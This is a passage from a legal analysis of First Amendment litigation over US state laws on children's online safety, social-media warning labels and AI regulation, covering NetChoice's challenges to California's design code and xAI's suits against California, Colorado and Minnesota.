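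California then settled, agreeing that the disputed provisions violate the First Amendment and paying X $345,576, and X dropped the rest of its challenge, according to Goldman's *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*. A final judgment in March 2025 permanently blocked the provisions, Frankfurt Kurnit's *Xed Out California Social Media Transparency Law Partially Enjoined* reports. That judgment rests on the settlement, and the only contested ruling supporting it was preliminary.

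### The attack on the coverage definition

After the 2024 ruling, NetChoice made a different argument against the whole design code. It argued that the coverage definition is itself content-based, so strict scrutiny applies to every duty in the Act. Freeman agreed and blocked the entire Act again in March 2025, as Legal Newsline reported. As a fallback, she also blocked seven provisions individually.

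The same three appeals judges reversed most of this on March 12, 2026. A service is "likely to be accessed by children" if it is reasonable to expect that children will use it, based on six indicators:

- it is directed to children, as COPPA defines that;
- reliable evidence shows that a significant number of children routinely use it;
- it carries advertisements marketed to children;
- it is substantially similar to a service that many children routinely use;
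- it has design elements known to interest children, such as games, cartoons or certain celebrities;
- the company's own research shows that children are a significant part of its audience.

Freeman thought a company could not apply these indicators without evaluating content. Smith (2026) accepted that this might be true of the indicators about cartoons and advertising. But he read the list as alternatives, any one of which is enough, and a company can measure its audience from traffic data without looking at anything it publishes. California's examples were ride-hailing services such as Lyft and ticket sellers such as Ticketmaster, which the Act covers if enough children use them, whatever content they carry. So unlike the risk-report duty, the definition does not raise the same First Amendment problem for every business.

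Smith conceded that few children may use these services. The record contained no evidence either way, and it was NetChoice's job to supply some. PayPal and Waymo, also among the state's examples, are NetChoice members, so NetChoice should have been able to get at least some of it.

The panel sent the question of whether the definition is content-neutral back to Freeman without deciding it. It also suggested that NetChoice could have brought an as-applied challenge for some of its members. NetChoice had pleaded one, but gave it a single sentence in its motion. Such a claim would face a standing obstacle, because the SB 976 ruling denied NetChoice standing for claims that depend on how each member's product works.

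The decision gives legislators a reason to define coverage by audience. District judges in Ohio, Georgia and several other states had found other laws' coverage definitions content-based, but those laws singled out social media or exempted sites such as news outlets. Tech Policy Press' *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* makes a similar point about drafting. Wide coverage may also make a law harder to challenge, as may the vague wording that the Harvard Law Review comment warned about.

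California has defended the Act throughout as a privacy law, an argument that failed for the risk reports but helped with age estimation. Freeman had blocked the age rule because she thought it would make companies decide which content suits each age group and collect more personal data. Smith noted that the rule does not mention restricting content, and that a company can avoid estimating ages by giving everyone the stronger privacy settings. California had also offered evidence of methods that need no more data. The panel lifted the block but left NetChoice one promising argument. The rule ties the required accuracy to the risks of a company's "data management practices". If that phrase means the same as it does in the risk-report provisions, the rule may still depend on judgments about content.

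### Why the data-use and dark-pattern rules were too vague

NetChoice kept its injunction against four data-use limits and the ban on dark patterns. It won only on vagueness grounds, since even Judge Freeman had rejected its free-speech challenge to these rules.

California argued that "materially detrimental" has a plain meaning, and gave examples such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser or to recommend tobacco. Smith answered that extreme cases are easy, but that the Act doesn't make clear whether lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings count. The Act also refers to harm to "a child", so a company with millions of young users could be liable because one of them reacted badly to a feature.

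The state's explanation of "best interests" did not make the phrase clear either. California borrowed it from family law, where a judge applies it to one child after hearing the facts. A website would have to decide in advance what is best for every child who might use it. The Act punishes only harm that a business knows of or has reason to know of, but that limit does not help a business that cannot tell which harms are forbidden.

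California can rewrite these rules to make them clearer. A list of harmful subjects would give companies better notice, but it would probably make the law content-based. Naming particular practices, such as selling children's location data, or particular interface tricks would be safer. The 2024 ruling had already suggested defining data practices and product designs without reference to content.

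### Whether the rest of the Act can stand alone

When a court blocks part of a law, it has to decide whether the rest is severable, meaning it can stay in force without the blocked part. California courts ask whether the remaining text still makes grammatical sense, whether it can work by itself, and whether the legislature would have passed it alone. By 2026 the parties disputed only the last question, and only with respect to the 90-day grace period.

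NetChoice argued that the legislature would not have passed the Act without the grace period, and Freeman agreed because lawmakers had approved the bill only after adding it. Smith was not persuaded, because the same round of amendments changed other provisions, including the age and dark-pattern rules, and nothing showed that the grace period won the votes. The question is also whether lawmakers would have preferred part of the law to no law, which is easier for the state to show. The panel lifted the block but left open whether the rest of the Act could stand without the grace period. A win for NetChoice on this point would be strange, because its own successful attack on the risk reports removed the grace period, and losing that concession to business would then void the whole Act.

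| Provision | September 2023 | August 2024 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reports and grace period | Blocked | Still blocked | Still blocked | Still blocked |
| Age estimation | Blocked | Block lifted | Blocked again | Block lifted |
| Data-use limits | Blocked | Block lifted | Blocked again | Four still blocked as vague |
| Dark patterns | Blocked | Block lifted | Blocked again | Still blocked as vague |
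| Enforcing a company's own published policies | Blocked | Block lifted | Blocked again | Not at issue in the appeal |

The case is now back before Freeman. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) called the decision the Ninth Circuit's third rebuke of NetChoice's broad challenges, while Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) stressed that several of the Act's most consequential provisions remain blocked. In March the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) was uncertain whether NetChoice would renew its challenge. The last time NetChoice did, California agreed to delay enforcement temporarily, so the provisions that no court is blocking may still go unenforced. The district court appears not to have ruled again by early December 2026.

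### The warning-label suits

Warning labels are a simpler kind of compelled speech. The state writes the message, and the company has to show it to its users. NetChoice is fighting such laws in four states.

NetChoice has already won an injunction in Colorado, Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* notes, and the state has appealed to the Tenth Circuit. Colorado argued there that its law requires only "factual, research-based information" about the health effects of the companies' own products, according to MediaPost's *Colorado Battles Tech Group Over Media Warnings* (2026). The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, had told the court in July that the message is "neither factual nor uncontroversial", MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026) reported. Both sides chose their words to fit the *Zauderer* test.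 The appeal was still pending in August.

Minnesota's law requires a warning every time someone opens a platform. In an amended complaint, NetChoice called the effect of social media on mental health a subject of "intense scholarly and social debate" (MediaPost, *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law*, 2026). In July, the state's attorney general opposed an injunction (MediaPost, *Minnesota Battles Big Tech Over Warning Labels For Social Media*, 2026).

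NetChoice's two newest suits challenge laws that have not yet taken effect. It sued over California's label law in October, arguing that the state may not force companies to deliver its message (Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*). In November it challenged a New York law that requires repeated mental-health warnings from January 1, 2027 (EconoTimes, *NetChoice Challenges New York’s Social Media Warning Law Before 2027 Start*, 2026). NetChoice also argues that forcing users to view the warnings obstructs their access to protected speech (Mion, *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label*, 2026).

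The design code ruling helps NetChoice less in these cases than its language about mouthpieces suggests. A risk report requires a company to give the government its own opinion, whereas a label gives customers a fixed message about the product they are using. The Ninth Circuit has treated warnings on retail products as commercial speech. California therefore has a reasonable argument against strict scrutiny. It can also cite *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), in which the same court held that a required statement is not controversial merely because it is connected to a controversial issue.

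Much will then depend on each label's exact wording. The states have evidence, including the Surgeon General's advisory that Judge Clay relied on in Ohio, but evidence can justify a precaution without making every warning about the risk a plain fact. A label stating that studies have linked heavy use to depression would be much easier to defend as factual than one stating that social media damages mental health.

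## The same arguments against state AI laws

Companies rather than trade associations have filed most of the First Amendment suits against state AI laws. Three of the main suits come from xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the chatbot Grok. As of early December 2026, NetChoice does not appear to have sued over an AI statute. Its newest suits, against New York and Vermont, concern children's online safety (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*).

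NetChoice also testifies against AI bills and files friend-of-the-court briefs. It lists one brief supporting X and the video site Rumble against a California law on election deepfakes, and another supporting the AI company Anthropic in a music publisher's lawsuit, which does not involve a state AI law. When xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, NetChoice issued a statement in support, citing *Moody* and arguing that every stage of AI development involves protected editorial judgments.

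That is a broad reading of *Moody*, which protected feeds shaped by a platform's written standards. Colorado's law mainly concerned software that helps decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. A mortgage applicant's score is much less like a newspaper's opinion page than Facebook's feed is.

### Training data: *xAI v. Bonta*

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the datasets came from, roughly how large they are, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. The requirement took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers systems released since 2022, even free ones. The law has no size threshold and no penalties of its own. In *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, Popular AI (2026) expects the state to enforce it through its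 general unfair competition law.

xAI sued on December 29, 2025. It argued that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets and is unconstitutionally vague. Unlike NetChoice, it brought only an as-applied challenge, so it did not have to account for every other developer the law covers. But this limited its vagueness claim. xAI asked whether a company must describe the data behind models it licenses from others, and federal district judge Jesus Bernal answered that xAI had not alleged that it has any such models.

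Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. In the extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, he says the summaries are probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models, for example by showing whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI had argued that California's real aim was to influence the output of xAI's models on contested subjects. Bernal traced the language about bias to a labor federation that supported the bill, and found nothing like it in the statute. AB 587, by contrast, had required X to report how it defined hate speech and misinformation.

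He then applied *Central Hudson*, the stricter of the two tests for commercial speech. He was inclined to find the summaries factual and uncontroversial, as the other test, *Zauderer*, requires, but the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside misleading advertising. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning under *Central Hudson*, but an injunction requires that winning be likely. Further evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers, or that California demands more than it needs.

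The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28. The law remains in force, and Bernal has paused his proceedings. xAI wants strict scrutiny and says that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. California replies that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is awkward for California because the statute's list of topics is open-ended.

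The summaries that companies have already posted help both sides. OpenAI's summary lists broad categories such as public material, data from partners and information from users, and xAI's is similarly general. Such summaries reveal little to competitors, which weakens the trade-secret claim. They also give customers little information, which could hurt California more under *Central Hudson* than under *Zauderer*.

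Several groups want the court to use the lenient test. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil-society groups, compares the summaries to an ingredient label. The brief relies on *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit treated Oregon's drug-price reports as commercial speech even though companies write them only because the law requires it. That ruling helps answer one of the court's reasons for treating the design code's risk reports differently. However, a request to stay *Stolfi* was pending when the groups filed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, also supports California. It argues for relaxed review of laws that give the public accurate information about products, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* page.

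Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains why these groups care about a fairly modest statute. If the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to training-data summaries, companies could use the ruling to challenge nearly any disclosure requirement, including the safety disclosures that California, New York and Illinois demand from leading AI developers. A ruling based on vagueness or trade secrets would threaten fewer other laws. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups behind the brief, thought xAI would probably lose but that the consequences of a loss for California would be too serious to ignore.

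Bernal's middle course would also have a drawback for the states, since it lets a court ask whether a shorter disclosure would be enough. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, a commentary from the research group LawAI, conclude that transparency laws remain viable but that states can no longer count on lenient review. They point out that courts have refused to apply *Zauderer* to cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagree about the risk. They advise states to require facts about a product rather than judgments, and not to make companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. AB 2013 mostly fits that advice, though laws that require a developer to assess its own risks fit it less well.

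### Duties to prevent discrimination: *xAI v. Weiser*

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, covered AI systems that substantially influence decisions about employment, housing, lending, education and similar matters. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including unintended differences in outcomes between groups. Developers also had to disclose how they trained a system and what risks of discrimination it posed.

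xAI sued on April 9, 2026. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, list its speech claims: the Act compelled speech, discriminated by content and viewpoint, and burdened users' speech. xAI added claims under the Commerce Clause and the Equal Protection Clause, and a vagueness claim.

On April 24 the US Justice Department moved to join the case, but only to make an equal protection argument. Justice Department (2026) argued that the Act's liability for unintended disparities pushes companies to adjust their results by race or sex. It also objected to the Act's exemption for systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which it said allows companies to discriminate on purpose.

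Winning on the First Amendment claim would help developers whose models produce output that a court regards as expression. An equal-protection win would not depend on whether the output was expression, but it could threaten older civil-rights laws that also impose liability for unintended disparities.

Colorado had a good answer to at least part of the speech claim. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the case about military recruiters at law schools, the Supreme Court treated a ban on racial discrimination in hiring as a rule about conduct, even though it forces an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. That reasoning easily covers software that ranks job applicants. xAI could cite the Massachusetts parade case, in which the state had applied an anti-discrimination law to people expressing a message. xAI's strongest argument was probably against the duty to disclose discrimination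 risks, which, like California's risk reports, required a company to give its opinion on a contested subject.

No court has ruled on any of this. On April 27 Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung suspended enforcement because xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked him to. They expected the legislature might rewrite the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The state may not pursue violations that occur before, or within 14 days after, a ruling on xAI's planned motion for a preliminary injunction. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) counted the case as the first win for the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force, but that overstates an order Colorado had agreed to.

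SB 26-189 repealed and replaced Colorado's AI Act on May 14 and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) says the new law shifts the focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. The lawsuit may have hastened the change, but Governor Jared Polis and the industry had wanted a revision since 2024. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a federal proposal still singled out the repealed law.

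Denver Gazette's *Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules* reports that, under the agreed terms, xAI must file its motion within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules for the old law or its replacement. The state scheduled a hearing on those rules for October 26. As of early October, enforcement was still suspended and the case was continuing, according to Mills's (2026) *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. xAI will probably need to revise its complaint before filing the motion, since the complaint attacked a statute that Colorado has since replaced.

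### Limits on what AI may produce

A law that forbids particular AI-generated content looks more like ordinary censorship, and California has already lost a case over two such laws. In 2024 it passed AB 2839, which restricted distributing deceptive AI content about candidates and elections, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris campaign ad using an imitation of her voice, challenged both laws in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The court combined his case with suits by X, Rumble and the satire site The Babylon Bee.

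Federal district judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024. He found it content-based and too broad, and noted that the label it required on parody would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. In August 2025 he issued final decisions against both laws, ruling that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment and that Section 230 overrode AB 2655, as NetChoice had argued in its brief.

The First Amendment ruling is the more useful one for AI companies. A developer would have trouble relying on Section 230, because an image from its own model is hard to describe as other people's content.

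xAI's case against Minnesota has so far turned on timing. The state's "nudification" law bars website operators and software developers from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts that the original photo did not show. Penalties reach $500,000 per violation. Only one legislator voted against it. In defending the law, the state cited an estimate that Grok had generated about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

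Minnesota's governor signed the state's AI nudification law in May 2026, and xAI sued on July 27, five days before it took effect. The company calls the law an overbroad, content-based restriction. eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* reports xAI's objections that the law can reach some consensual images and can make a provider liable for what users do even if the provider has safeguards.

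Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI a temporary restraining order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4. He reasoned that a company that "genuinely feared irreparable harm" would have sued sooner, as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He also found that the public interest weighed heavily in the state's favor. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes.

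Frank had refused to put Minnesota's nudification law on hold, but on October 2 the Eighth Circuit did so while the litigation continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so it is little indication of whether the law is valid. xAI had waited less than three months to seek an injunction. In February the same court had let Minnesota keep enforcing its election-deepfake law because a challenger had waited 16 months to seek one, Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported.

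If the courts reach the First Amendment, Minnesota can cite a 2020 decision in which its supreme court upheld a ban on sharing private sexual images without consent, even under strict scrutiny. That law punished people who shared the images, whereas the new one regulates the tool. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argues that the new law is not narrowly tailored. An exception for images made with the subject's consent would remove one of xAI's better arguments.

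### Laws that courts have not yet tested

No court appears to have ruled on the speech issues raised by state laws on companion chatbots or on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. The table and discussion below are therefore analysis based on the closest existing cases.

| Duty | Likeliest claim | State's best answer | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell chatbot users that they are talking to an AI | Compelled speech | The notice is factual and uncontroversial | *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* |
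| Prevent chatbot content that encourages self-harm | Content-based limit on speech | The output may not be protected speech, and preventing suicide is a compelling interest | *Garcia v. Character Technologies* |
| Avoid features that make minors emotionally dependent | Vagueness | The law names particular design practices | The design code ruling on dark patterns |
| Publish a safety framework and risk assessments | Compelled opinion | The subject is the danger of the company's own product | The design code ruling on risk reports |
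| Report serious safety incidents | Compelled speech | The reports state facts | *PhRMA v. Stolfi* |

California's SB 243 requires companion-chatbot operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI when a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Operators must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546 impose similar duties.

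The AI notice is the easiest part of these laws to defend because nobody disputes that a chatbot is a machine. The break reminder is harder to defend under *Zauderer* because "take a break" is advice rather than a fact. Companies could compare the reminder to the social media warnings that NetChoice is challenging, though a reminder that makes no medical claim is less controversial.

The validity of rules on self-harm content depends more on whether a chatbot's output is speech. Minnesota's supreme court held in 2014 that the state could punish a person for assisting a suicide but not merely for encouraging or advising one. If chatbot output had the same protection as human speech, a state would need to show that its rule was narrow. FIRE maintains that the First Amendment applies to AI as it does to other means of communication, and that governments should rely first on existing laws, such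 as those against fraud and defamation. *Garcia* gives states some room to argue that chatbot output is not speech.

Washington also restricts techniques that draw minors into an emotional relationship with a chatbot. Judge Davila's order on California's feed law helps Washington if the rule covers features that prolong use regardless of subject. It helps less if the rule controls what the chatbot says, for example by forbidding it to tell a child "I'll be lonely." Listing the forbidden phrases would avoid vagueness but make the law look content-based.

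California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and information about how they assess and reduce risks, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. A challenger would probably start with the design code ruling, because deciding whether a model could cause a catastrophe takes judgment. California could reply that the ruling left room for reports on risks other than harmful speech. A developer's assessment of whether its model could help someone build a weapon is much closer to an ordinary safety report, although a model's dangerous answers are also words.

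The states' case is weaker on whether these disclosures are commercial speech. Bernal relied on the fact that training-data summaries help customers compare models. A catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product, so a safety framework is less closely tied to a sale. The states could answer that business customers also care about safety and that developers already describe it publicly. The brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites documents that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have published about individual models. Incident reports are easier to defend because they record events.

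A Ninth Circuit decision in xAI's case would bind federal trial courts in California, Washington and Oregon, but not those in New York or Illinois. Congress or a federal agency could also override the frontier laws without a court ruling on the First Amendment claims. President Trump's December 2025 executive order told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, that work was stalled in June 2026 because the Commerce Department had not finished the review of state laws that was supposed to come first.
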